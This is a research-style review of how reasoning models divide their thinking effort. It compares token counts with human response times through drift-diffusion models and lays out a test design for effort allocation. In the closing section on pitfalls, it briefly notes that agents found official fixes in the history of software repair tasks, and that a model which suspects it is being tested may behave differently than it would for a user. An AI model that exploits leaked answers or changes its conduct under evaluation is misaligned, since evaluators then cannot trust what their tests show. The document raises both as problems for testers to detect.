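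*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this puzzle and three others, with 25 attempts at each size. On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did at least as well as those with it and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, accuracy was close to zero with or without thinking.

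The number of thinking tokens first rose with puzzle size, then fell near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most responses were well below the 64,000-token limit. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues think this reflects a basic limit on how these models reason.

The collapse in accuracy could be due to accumulating errors, as in the neighbour-swapping puzzle, because the models had to write out every move. If each move has a 1% chance of error, a model will solve 73% of puzzles that need 31 moves, 8% of those that need 255 and almost none that need 1,023. Accuracy can therefore collapse without any sudden loss of ability. This would also explain why giving the models the correct algorithm didn't help, since they still had to write out every move. A model with a code interpreter could have run a short program instead.

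Some large puzzles are also unfair tests. The solution to Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes 8,191 moves, and a 64,000-token limit leaves fewer than eight tokens for each. In River Crossing, another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together. The study used a boat that holds three people for more than three pairs, but no solution exists with that boat for six or more pairs, so a model would be right to give up.

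These objections don't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, where the 255 moves required fit easily within the limit. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Because it could write more than 100 correct Tower of Hanoi moves, a constant error rate per move can't explain both results. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

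The fall in effort is separate from the fall in accuracy. A model with almost no chance of success may be right to stop early, as the best lengths under a per-token penalty showed. The study doesn't show whether the models stopped sensibly or too soon, because it didn't make them think longer on the puzzles where their effort fell.

### Heavy spending on problems that models rarely solve

Newer models show nearly the opposite pattern on exam and programming questions. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared token use with difficulty across nine settings of OpenAI models, judging difficulty by how often models solved each problem. Token use generally rose as problems got harder, though it varied widely and was often large on problems that models almost never solved. Gemini 3 Pro instead used about 20,000 tokens on most problems, whatever their difficulty.

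The two studies used problems of different difficulty. The largest puzzles were far beyond what the models could do, while Du and colleagues chose problems that a group of representative models solved between 10% and 90% of the time. They also picked the 200 problems on which token use differed most between models, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how much token use varies.

Du and colleagues call long attempts at rarely solved problems a form of overthinking, but such attempts can be worth making even if they usually fail. Comparing results at different effort settings is more informative. When GPT-5.5 went from medium to xhigh effort, its average output grew from 4,692 tokens to 13,271, and its accuracy rose from 86% to 90%. It solved eight more of the 200 problems for an extra $51, or about $6.40 per additional problem.

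The benchmark's own score ranks medium effort slightly higher, at 82.2 compared with 81.6. Its formula, where T is the average number of output tokens, is

score = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + T/10,000)

With a weight of 8 instead of 10, xhigh would come first. The right weight depends on the user. For problems like these, xhigh is the best choice for a user who values a correct answer at $10, and medium is the best choice for one who values it at $1.

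## Whether model thinking behaves like human evidence accumulation

In the drift-diffusion model, people add up evidence as it arrives and answer once they have enough. Hard tasks take longer because the evidence builds slowly, and people can change how much they require before answering. A language model could also take longer on hard tasks without adding up evidence or changing how much it requires. Comparing human response times with model token counts mostly tests whether the same tasks are hard for both, so experiments that control the evidence are needed to test for the other two features.

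### Response times and token counts

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues made the best-known comparison in 2025. They compared people's response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and abstract pattern puzzles. MIT News reported that people took their time over the same problems that required the most processing from the models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the study's correlations between reasoning tokens and human response time as 0.57 on average within each kind of task and 0.97 across the seven task averages.

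The correlation of 0.57 within tasks is more informative than the 0.97, which rests on only seven averages. Almost any solver that writes out its steps will write more for a long logic puzzle than for a short sum, so comparing problems within a task is a stricter test. The within-task correlation accounts for about a third of the variation between problems.

Three letters disputed what these correlations mean, and de Varda and colleagues answered each one. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if tokens work for a model as thinking time does for a person, changing the number of tokens should change accuracy. They varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks, including a condition with no reasoning, and accuracy barely changed on five. The model also used about as many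 tokens to add single-digit numbers as to add double-digit numbers, although people took longer on the double-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that training data paired harder problems with longer demonstrations, and that the models reproduce this pattern without responding to difficulty.

Flat accuracy is weak evidence if the tasks are easy for the model. Someone who gets nearly every sum right has little to gain from extra care, but may still take longer over the bigger sums. The explanation based on demonstrations also seems incomplete. R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer when training rewarded correct answers and provided no demonstrations to copy. Hu and Wang also cite an earlier study of models trained only to imitate reasoning models' responses. These models had an average correlation with human times of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Imitation seems to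 pass on part of the pattern, although the two groups of models may differ in other ways, such as size.

The second letter was by Yueqing Hu, who is also the first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. It argued that written reasoning may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next without describing the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the text doesn't need to be a faithful description, and that people's accounts of their own thinking aren't faithful either. This is a good defense of a claim about length, because an inaccurate account can still be longer for harder problems.

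Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. A bird and a car, for example, both take longer to make longer journeys. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim is about what a problem requires of a solver, not the steps the solver takes. That defends the correlation, but it also means the correlation is not evidence that models accumulate evidence as people do.

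### The same correlation at every effort setting

Hu and Wang asked whether the match with human times depends on the effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the pattern puzzles because these seem to depend on visual skills. The human times came from earlier experiments with 24 to 310 people per task. The correlations should rise with the setting if more effort makes the models more human-like, or peak at medium if low effort causes underthinking and high effort causes overthinking.

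| Effort | Average match within tasks | Correlation across tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.570 | 0.893 |
| Medium | 0.567 | 0.887 |
| High | 0.562 | 0.892 |

(The middle column averages the correlations after a standard rescaling.)

The correlations did neither. The data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting made no difference as if it did, which is statistically inconclusive. Hu and Wang put more weight on how close the averages are. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems and the setting only limits how much it can write.

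But the effort setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning. On both kinds of arithmetic, the models used about the same number of tokens at high effort as at low. Correlating two nearly identical sets of token counts with the same human times has to give nearly the same result. The differences were larger on the logic and relational tasks, though still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang acknowledged in their methods that invariance would be uninformative if the setting failed to change length.

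Even a large change in length might barely change the correlations. For three tasks with drift rates of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a decision threshold of 2, the drift-diffusion model gives mean decision times of 1.9, 3.0 and 3.7. Doubling the threshold, which represents a far more cautious person, raises these to 4.0, 7.7 and 12.2. The logarithms of the two sets of times still have a correlation of 0.99, so both sets would correlate about equally well with a third set of times. A stable correlation is therefore compatible with either a fixed threshold or one that changes a great deal.

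The study's arithmetic results are better evidence of shared difficulty. Hu and Wang compared addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that need it, two numbers with three, and one digit with two, using both numerals and number words. In 47 of 48 cases, the models wrote more for the version that is harder for people. These cases are not independent, because they are the same 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that barely changed the models' output. Still, some details also match. Carrying slowed people reliably with numerals but not with number words, and gpt-oss-120b also wrote reliably more for carrying with numerals. A general habit of writing long answers wouldn't explain that. The arithmetic results are also compatible with Vankov and colleagues' finding about digits, since a difference can be in the same direction as the human one but much smaller.

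### Choosing the better explanation

In arithmetic and formal logic, a model might learn which kinds of problem look hard and write more for those. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule this out with a task without such formal cues. Abductive reasoning means choosing the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and people later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance.

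The study used 160 such items, and each of the 120 participants answered 40. Longer items took people longer to read, so Arthur removed the part of response time and token count that text length predicted. The remaining correlations between the two for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. Even gpt-oss-120b's token counts explained only 35% of the variation in human times that was consistent enough to predict.

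DeepSeek-V3, which has no training in long reasoning, reached a correlation of 0.20 when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on V3, reached 0.33, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of the match may therefore come from ordinary language training. Single runs probably understate the match, though. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b at its recommended temperature, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55, much as averaging over many people gives a steadier measure of how long an item takes.

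People and models also tended to fail on the same items. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the items R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Since guessing would give 50%, some of the items R1 got wrong may have misleading wording or a debatable official answer, which would lead both people and models to answer incorrectly.

An appendix reports the result that bears most directly on an adjustable threshold. Arthur ran gpt-oss-20b on all the items at low and at high effort. The correlation with human times was about the same (0.34 and 0.30), but accuracy changed on the items that people found hardest:

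| Items | Correct at low effort | Correct at high effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest third for people (52) | 28 | 36 |
| All others (108) | 104 | 102 |

A higher threshold should have this effect, because easy items leave few errors to remove. The result also weakens Vankov and colleagues' objection, since accuracy rose with effort where it had room to. But the result comes from one model, and the higher accuracy could also come from better use of each token. It does show that the effort setting can change performance on hard items without changing the match with human times.

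Items that take people longer also don't always take models more tokens. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people's response times with models' token counts on pseudowords, invented strings that look like real words. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to use more tokens on the items that took people longer, but not in every experiment, and DeepSeek-R1's token counts showed no relation to human times. Perhaps people judge an invented word by an impression of its sound and spelling, and a model has few steps to write out for such a judgment.

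### Spending more on failures

The correlations in the earlier studies all compare different problems. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, also compared failed and successful attempts at the same problem. As in the earlier studies, people and all five reasoning models took longer on harder problems. But on the same problem, the models used more tokens when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time when they got it wrong.

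Wang reads this as a difference in how people and models allocate thought, even though both respond to difficulty. A fixed decision threshold would produce the models' pattern if the drift rate varied between attempts at the same problem. The human pattern suggests that some people gave up, or were less careful from the start and so answered sooner and less accurately. Response times in a long puzzle can therefore reflect willingness to continue as well as how fast evidence builds. A model can match people's average times across problems and still use a different rule for stopping.

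### How models weight the evidence

The second kind of test controls exactly what evidence the model receives. Xue and colleagues showed models one letter per conversation turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The software filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply at every turn but the last, so the model always received the whole sequence. The model then answered either directly or after reasoning, with the same history in both cases.

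The ideal method is to keep a running total, adding one each time the first target appears and subtracting one each time the second does. The coin tester in the sequential probability ratio test keeps the same total, but here the number of observations is fixed. Because the right answer depends only on the total, a letter should count equally wherever it appears.

To find out how much each position did count, Xue and colleagues estimated an integration kernel, a set of weights from the equation

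preference for the first target = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error

Here xᵢ is +1 if letter i is the first target, −1 if it is the second and 0 for any other letter. The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, and b is a constant bias. Over many sequences, the weight wᵢ shows how much a letter in position i moves the final preference. Perfect counting would give every position the same weight.

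The seven models' direct answers were far from this. They gave slightly raised weight to letters at the start, low weight to those in the middle and much higher weight to those at the end, a pattern known as a recency effect. Suppose a model counts the last ten letters three times as much as the others. If a sequence has 22 As followed by 18 Bs, the As add up to 22 and the Bs to 38, so the model wrongly chooses B. Judged by the probability they gave to the right answer, direct answers were on average worse than an uninformed guess in all but the two conditions with the widest margins.

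Recency is not always a fault. In a changing environment, older evidence deserves less weight, but nothing changes in this task.

After reasoning, the weights were nearly equal and the answers were better. In the selected examples of reasoning, the models went back through the letters, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes checked them. When producing the final answer, the models still paid most attention to the first and last letters of the original sequence, but in the examples they also used the counts they had just written. This is reasonable evidence that reasoning lets a model accumulate evidence evenly by keeping a running total in the text. It is weaker evidence about what happens without reasoning, because a model answering directly might form a count internally and then ignore it, and Xue and colleagues did not test for such a count.

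In a typical dots experiment, closer decisions take longer. The models' reasoning got much longer as the number of letters rose, but only slightly longer as the margin narrowed. That makes it look unlike human accumulation, but an exact counter would do the same. With 40 letters, the result is certain once one target has appeared 21 times. If the letters come in random order, this happens after these average numbers of letters:

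| Count of each target | Letters needed to be certain |
| --- | --- |
| 21 and 19 | 39 |
| 22 and 18 | 37 |
| 24 and 16 | 34 |

Even a counter that stops as soon as it is certain saves only five letters when the margin is four times as wide. Large savings require accepting some errors, as the coin tester does by stopping at a lead of five. The models' reasoning lengths therefore look more like those of a procedure that works through the whole list than those of one that stops at a threshold.

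In a further experiment, the models could learn from experience by playing ten 20-letter games in one conversation, without reasoning. They could answer before the last letter, and after each game they were told whether they had been right. Their performance got worse over the games. They became more confident, and the last letter gained even more weight. The kernels include only games in which a model waited for all 20 letters, so they can't show whether feedback made the models stop earlier or later.

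All seven models are fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token, and much larger models may count better without reasoning. The study compares the models with an ideal counter. It had no human participants, so the comparison with people rests on earlier research.

### Gathering evidence and using it

In the letter task, the software supplies all the evidence, but Guiomar and colleagues let people and models choose which evidence to gather. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. Players press one button per round for two to 15 rounds, and up to three buttons may be unavailable in each round. They then name the button they think favours red. Only this final choice counts, so players press buttons only to gather information.

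The ideal player starts with a 25% probability for each button and updates it by Bayes' rule. If button A shows red, its probability rises to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5%

If the button shows green, the probability that it is the special one falls to 6.25%. Green is stronger evidence than red because the special button rarely shows green. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that the best policy is to keep pressing whichever available button is currently most likely to be special, and to name the most likely button at the end. This policy succeeds in only 67.8% of games because a short game provides little evidence.

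They then split each player's shortfall into two parts:

sampling loss = ideal success − success if the player had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence they gathered

inference loss = success with that best conclusion − actual success

The table shows the results for 46 people who played 100 games each and for eight reasoning models. (The low-effort figures are worked out from the average improvements between low and high effort.)

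| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal player | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | 61% |
| Models at low effort | 8.1 points | 13.8 points | 46% |
| Models at high effort | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | 60% |

At high effort, the models did about as well as people overall. People gathered evidence almost perfectly, while the models gathered worse evidence but drew better conclusions from what they had. More reasoning reduced the models' inference loss by 10.9 points (79%) and their sampling loss by only 3.0 points (37%). Inference therefore improved more even relative to its larger initial loss.

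Part of the models' sampling loss came from choosing unavailable buttons, which the human version of the game prevented. When Guiomar and colleagues left out games with such choices, high effort still improved inference more than sampling. The number of tokens doesn't explain the difference either, since gpt-oss-20b at high effort used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on sampling rounds, where reasoning helped less, and 2,000 to 5,000 on final decisions.

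To explain the losses, the researchers fitted a behavioural model to each player's choices. One parameter, β, describes memory, and when it is zero, all evidence counts equally. When β is positive, evidence from n rounds ago has a weight of exp(−βn), so with β at 0.2, five-round-old evidence counts 37% as much as new evidence. When β is negative, older evidence counts more than newer evidence. Another parameter, κ, describes how closely the final choice follows the evidence. Suppose memory is perfect, one button has a 60% probability and the others share the rest equally. A player with κ at 1 chooses the most probable button 60% of the time, while one with κ at 3 chooses it 97% of the time. Other parameters cover habits such as preferring a particular button or repeating the last press.

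Higher effort generally moved β towards zero and raised κ. Among the language models, κ alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss. In one 15-round game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b's activations stayed close to their usual pattern for C, but at high effort they moved to the pattern for A by round 14. One game is not enough to tell how typical this is, and the researchers did not change the activations to test whether they affected the choice.

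In both the memory task and the letter-counting experiment, which are quite different, reasoning made models weight evidence more evenly over time. This is the best support so far for the accumulation part of the human account, but people and models may still accumulate evidence by different processes. Centaur, a family of models trained on data from human psychology experiments, did no better than chance at the memory task, so learning to imitate people's choices in other tasks did not produce the strategy people use in this one.

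κ may look like a decision threshold, since both make choices more accurate, but they are different things. A player with a low κ often names a button that the evidence doesn't favour. A player with a low threshold names the favoured button after less evidence. The game fixes the number of rounds in advance, so neither people nor models ever had to decide whether they had seen enough.

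## Building a test of effort allocation from a decision model

A test of effort allocation has to let the model decide when to stop, then compare that choice with the alternatives. This design uses short questions with exact answers and a model whose reasoning the tester can read and cut short.

### Choosing the items

The tester first needs to know how hard each item is for the model. Published difficulty labels are a poor guide. Gjølbye and colleagues based their difficulty estimates on a Rasch model, which gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

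chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Their estimates correlated at only 0.42 with the official levels of MATH problems and 0.55 with the ratings of programming problems. For a test of one model, the simplest method is to run each item many times and record the solve rate.

Questions that a model solves only some of the time are the most informative. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sorted mathematics questions by how often three Qwen3 models solved them. Accuracy varied with response length mainly on questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and accuracy was highest when responses were close to the average length of the correct ones.

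The peak is weaker evidence than it looks, because He and colleagues measured each length relative to the correct responses. Suppose correct and wrong responses are equally common and have the same average length, but the lengths of the wrong ones have twice the standard deviation. Accuracy will then be 67% at the average length and 31% at two of the correct responses' standard deviations from it, even if changing the length wouldn't affect accuracy. The choice of items is still sensible, since accuracy can't rise much from 98% or fall much from 2%.

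The runs used to sort items by difficulty must be separate from the runs used as the baseline. A model that solves an item half the time has a 14% chance of succeeding at most twice in eight attempts. The item would then be classed as hard, and the model would seem to improve on it in the next condition even if that condition had no effect. This may have affected another experiment by He and colleagues, which trained a model to write less. Accuracy rose on questions that the original model had solved 25% to 50% of the time and fell slightly on the easiest ones. Chance alone would produce this pattern if the same runs were used to sort the questions and to measure baseline accuracy.

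A reasonable set has 20 items that the model almost always solves, 20 that it solves 25% to 75% of the time and 20 that it almost never solves. The easy items reveal wasted effort, and the hardest ones show whether the model stops when more effort is unlikely to help. Some of the easy items should be unlike the problems in the model's training. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning length followed difficulty to some extent on problems like those in training, but that a model often wrote at great length on trivial problems of other kinds.

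### Crossing difficulty, instructions and stakes

Each item appears under every combination of instruction and stated cost.

| Factor | Levels | What it should change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty | Almost always solved, sometimes solved, almost never solved | Drift rate |
| Instruction | Fast, neutral, careful | Decision threshold |
| Stated cost of an error | 50 cents, $5 | Decision threshold |

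The prompt also gives a price for reasoning, such as 1 cent per 1,000 tokens. Without a price, the model has no reason to stop while more reasoning could still help. Crossing the factors produces useful test cases in which they conflict, such as a request to be fast on a question where an error costs $5.

The earlier formula predicts how the best length should change with the stated penalty for an error. If some reasoning was already worthwhile, making the penalty ten times as large increases the best length by 2.3 × L, where L measures how slowly reasoning reduces the chance of error. That is about 1,150 tokens for an item with L = 500 and 4,600 for one with L = 2,000. On an item where reasoning doesn't help, the best length stays at zero. A model that adds the same number of tokens to every item is probably treating the penalty as a request for a longer answer.

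Human experiments have used stated penalties in this way. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged moving dots for money, sometimes with a deadline of 1.4 seconds. Missing the deadline cost ten times as much as a wrong answer. With the deadline, median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy from 87% to 78%.

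With 60 items, three instructions, two costs and 20 attempts at each combination, the test needs 7,200 responses. Each difficulty group then has 400 responses per condition, enough to distinguish a difference of about seven percentage points between two conditions from chance. With five attempts, the difference would have to be about 14 points. Every attempt should start in a new conversation because earlier exchanges can shorten the model's reasoning.

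### Tracing accuracy against length

The final answers give only one point per condition. To get a curve, the tester cuts each response at set points, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and forces a provisional answer. At each cut, Datta and colleagues add the end-of-thinking token and the opening words of an answer. A cut before the first reasoning token shows what the model can answer without thinking.

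Datta and colleagues found that provisional answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions briefly changed and then changed back about three times per response. They smooth out these flips by accepting a new answer only after it has appeared at several consecutive cuts. Smoothing helps to locate the last real change of answer, but the accuracy curve should use the raw answers, because those are what a user would get by stopping the model at a given cut.

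*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) instead measures how often the model eventually succeeds when it continues from the cut. This helps to find the step at which an attempt went wrong, but it can't show how accuracy changes with length. Averaged over all attempts, the chance of eventual success is the same at every cut, because it equals the solve rate. The paper proves that this chance rises on average among attempts that end correctly, so a tester who kept only those attempts would see steady progress on any item.

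Cutting reasoning short doesn't test whether more reasoning would help, so the tester also has to raise the budget for some attempts. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) raised the budget for coding attempts that had failed and lowered it for attempts that had succeeded. Such a test also needs reruns at the old budget, because some failed attempts will succeed on a second try without a larger budget.

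### Moving along the curve or moving the curve

*Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions* recounts the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren's description of a typical speed-accuracy curve. Accuracy starts at chance, rises steeply and then levels off.

If the careful instruction raises only the threshold, the model moves along its curve. It stops later and is right more often, but its provisional answers after 500 tokens are no better than under the fast instruction. If the instruction changes the drift, the curve moves, and accuracy differs at the same token count. The comparison should use cuts that nearly every response reaches in both conditions, because by later cuts many of the fast responses have ended, and the rest are mostly those where the model is having difficulty.

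*Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) crossed difficulty with instructions in people. It found that drift was lower on harder tasks and that the threshold was generally higher under accuracy instructions, where it also rose slightly with difficulty. Instructions sometimes change people's drift too, so a moved curve is a legitimate result. *Robustly estimating the marginal likelihood for cognitive models via importance sampling* (2019) reports that, when people judged whether strings of letters were words, a model in which instructions changed only the drift did better than one in which they changed only the threshold.

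### Estimating drift and threshold from token counts

In the drift-diffusion model, accuracy depends only on the product of drift and threshold, so it can't separate them. The spread of response times can. In 2007 Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Han van der Maas and Raoul Grasman published a method called EZ-diffusion that turns three measurements directly into estimates. It needs the share of right answers P, and the mean and variance V of the response times for right answers. For a language model, token counts take the place of times. With P above one half and the same units as before,

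g = ln(P / (1 − P))

drift v = (g × (P − 0.5 − g × P × (1 − P)) / V)^(1/4)

threshold a = g / (2v)

non-decision tokens = mean length − (a/v) × (2P − 1)

The last line covers tokens that don't contribute to the decision, such as those that restate the question. The table applies the formulas to constructed data for a question with two possible answers. No model produced these counts. Drift is per thousand tokens.

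| Constructed condition | Right | Mean tokens | Standard deviation | Drift | Threshold | Non-decision tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 73% | 530 | 185 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 300 |
| Neutral | 88% | 1,060 | 585 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 |
| Careful | 95% | 1,660 | 975 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 310 |
| Neutral, harder item | 73% | 1,225 | 740 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 300 |
| Told to double-check | 88% | 1,660 | 585 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 900 |

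In the neutral row, g is ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99. The expression in the inner brackets is 0.38 − 1.99 × 0.1056, or 0.170, and multiplying it by g gives 0.338. Dividing that by the variance, which is 0.585 squared, or 0.342, gives 0.99, whose fourth root rounds to 1.00. The threshold is 1.99/2, or 1.00. The decision takes 760 tokens, which leaves 300.

The fast condition and the harder item have the same accuracy, but the method attributes the fast condition's accuracy to a low threshold and the harder item's to low drift. The careful and double-check conditions have the same average response length, but only the careful condition has a higher threshold. The double-check instruction added 600 tokens to every response without making any of them more accurate.

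Units are an easy source of error. Wagenmakers's online calculator, *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, warns that converting milliseconds to seconds means dividing the variance by a million. The same is true of converting tokens to thousands of tokens, and dividing by only a thousand would make the estimated drift 5.6 times too low. Published estimates also usually use a noise of 0.1 and define separation as the full distance between the two limits, so on that scale the neutral row would have a drift of 0.10 and a separation of 0.20.

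The formulas give an answer whether or not the decision model fits the data, so the tester has to check its assumptions. Response lengths should have a long upper tail, right and wrong answers should be equally long, and the language model shouldn't favour one of the two answers from the start. Language models often write more when they are wrong, which violates the second assumption and makes the method underestimate the drift. Pooling different items has the same effect, so each item needs its own estimate.

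Estimates from 50 attempts vary considerably, but 250 attempts are usually enough. Running six items 250 times under each of the six combinations of instruction and cost would take 9,000 responses, more than the rest of the test. The method is therefore best used on only a few two-choice items, to check the curves from provisional answers.

### Fitting accuracy and length together

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapt a method from educational testing that fits correctness and response time together. Each language model has an ability and a speed, and each question has its own constants:

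chance of a correct answer = Φ(d × ability + e)

log(reasoning tokens) = w − s × speed + noise

Φ converts a score into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The constant e measures how easy the question is, and d measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The constant w sets the usual length of the reasoning for that question, and s measures how strongly length depends on a model's speed. If s is 0.5, a model one unit slower than average writes 1.65 times as much as an average one. The correlation between ability and speed across models is ρ. If ρ isn't zero, the length of a model's reasoning gives some information about its ability.

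Xu and colleagues ran over 80 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems. More capable models wrote longer responses on all four sets, and the correlation was stronger on the harder ones. Using response length as well as accuracy also improved predictions of which unseen questions a model would get right, reducing the average error from 0.269 to 0.183.

This makes the method useful for estimating ability from few questions, but unsuitable for scoring effort. On the 2025 AIME, it ranked a Qwen model with 14 correct answers above a related one with 15, because the first wrote longer reasoning (5,922 tokens on average, compared with 5,168). A model that wasted tokens could also rank higher. The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that any one of them would do better by writing more. If the analysis included the same model twice, once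 under the fast instruction and once under the careful one, its higher threshold under the careful instruction would look like higher ability.

The item constants are still useful for finding questions to remove before the test starts. A question with d near zero or negative doesn't separate strong models from weak ones, and Xu and colleagues note that a wrong answer key or a grading error can cause this.

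### Scoring the allocation

Guiomar and colleagues scored players by how far they fell short of an ideal player. A score for effort allocation can work the same way, with the ideal player limited to the tokens the model actually used. This separates how well a model distributes its effort from how much it spends in total. The score compares three average accuracies:

- the model's own accuracy
- the accuracy of one fixed length for every item, with the same total number of tokens
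- the accuracy of the best length for each item, again with the same total

allocation score = 1 − (best − model) / (best − fixed)

A perfect division of the tokens between items scores 1. A model that does only as well as the fixed length scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The table gives constructed accuracy curves for three items.

| Item | 500 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
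| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Middling | 30% | 45% | 65% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| Nearly hopeless | 5% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 9% |

Suppose the total is 6,000 tokens, so the fixed length is 2,000 per item. The best division gives the middling item 5,000 tokens and each of the others 500.

| Tokens for easy, middling, hopeless | Average accuracy | Score |
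| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 (fixed) | 56.0% | 0 |
| 500, 5,000, 500 (best) | 63.0% | 1 |
| 1,000, 4,000, 1,000 | 62.3% | 0.90 |
| 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 | 56.3% | 0.05 |
| 4,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 49.0% | −1 |

The fourth row's model always produces longer reasoning for harder items, yet it scores barely higher than using the fixed length. It would have scored highly if the test had measured the correlation between length and difficulty instead.

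The decision model represents stakes as weights on errors. If an error on the easy item counts more than three times as much as one on the others, the best division becomes 1,000, 4,000 and 1,000 tokens. A language model that divides its tokens the same way regardless of the stated stakes will lose points in at least one condition.

Evaluators should use half of the attempts to choose the best lengths and the other half to measure accuracy at those lengths, since using the same attempts for both would favor lengths that did well by chance. A model can score slightly above 1 because the ideal player uses one length per item, while the model can stop early on attempts that are going well. The curves should come from careful responses because these run longest, but a careful response that is cut off may be worse than one the model planned to keep short. A few runs with assigned budgets would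 show how large that difference is.

### What can spoil the test

Many commercial models hide their reasoning. The tester can still count the billed tokens, but can't cut the reasoning short or force a provisional answer. Instead, the tester can run the model at several effort settings to get a few points on the curve, although a setting may change the model's method as well as how long it reasons. The tester also has to count reasoning in the visible answer, or a model that moves its work there will look more efficient than it is.

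Repeated sampling requires some randomness. If the software always picks the most probable token, 20 attempts produce nearly the same response. Solve rates become 0% or 100%, and the EZ formula divides by a variance of zero. The developer's recommended sampling settings avoid this and match normal use.

It is hard to tell when an open-ended answer has changed or become correct. Datta and colleagues treated two search queries as the same if a measure of their similarity exceeded 0.9, but the choice of cutoff affects the result, and there is no such rule for essays. A test can instead show the model a finished answer and ask whether it is right, which also produces the two choices that EZ-diffusion needs. Guesses are then right half the time, so items that the model would solve 25% to 75% of the time unaided become items it judges correctly about 63% to 88% of the time.

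If an agent can find the solutions in its environment, the test may measure how well it searches rather than how it allocates effort. This happened with the software repair tasks whose history included the official fixes. Using new items, restricting internet access and reviewing the agent's records help to prevent or detect this problem. Memorised answers cause a similar problem, and the provisional answer at zero tokens helps to detect them.

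A model that suspects it is being tested may think harder than it would for a user, or it may ignore the stated costs because nobody will really lose $5. The people judging moving dots, by contrast, had real money at stake. To check for this problem, testers can put some of the same questions in ordinary-looking requests, where the situation implies the stakes, and compare the token counts. If the counts differ, the test describes the model's behavior only under test conditions.

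The last mistake is to treat the length a model chose as if the tester had assigned it, since that length also depends on how hard the item is and how the attempt is going. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), token count and accuracy had a correlation of −0.58, mainly because harder puzzles led to more tokens.

The same mistake would have reversed the result of Bogdan's experiment on uncertain questions. The effect of reasoning on those questions, relative to definite ones, was +0.42 on a log-odds scale when estimated from the number of steps each model wrote. Counting paragraphs instead of sentences as steps changed it to −0.39. An instrumental-variable estimate, which uses only the differences in step count caused by the assigned instructions, was −0.53 and agreed with the direct comparison of the assigned groups. The direct comparison is safer because the instrumental-variable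 method assumes that the instructions affect accuracy only through the number of steps, and an instruction to consider many angles could also make a model more willing to commit to an answer.
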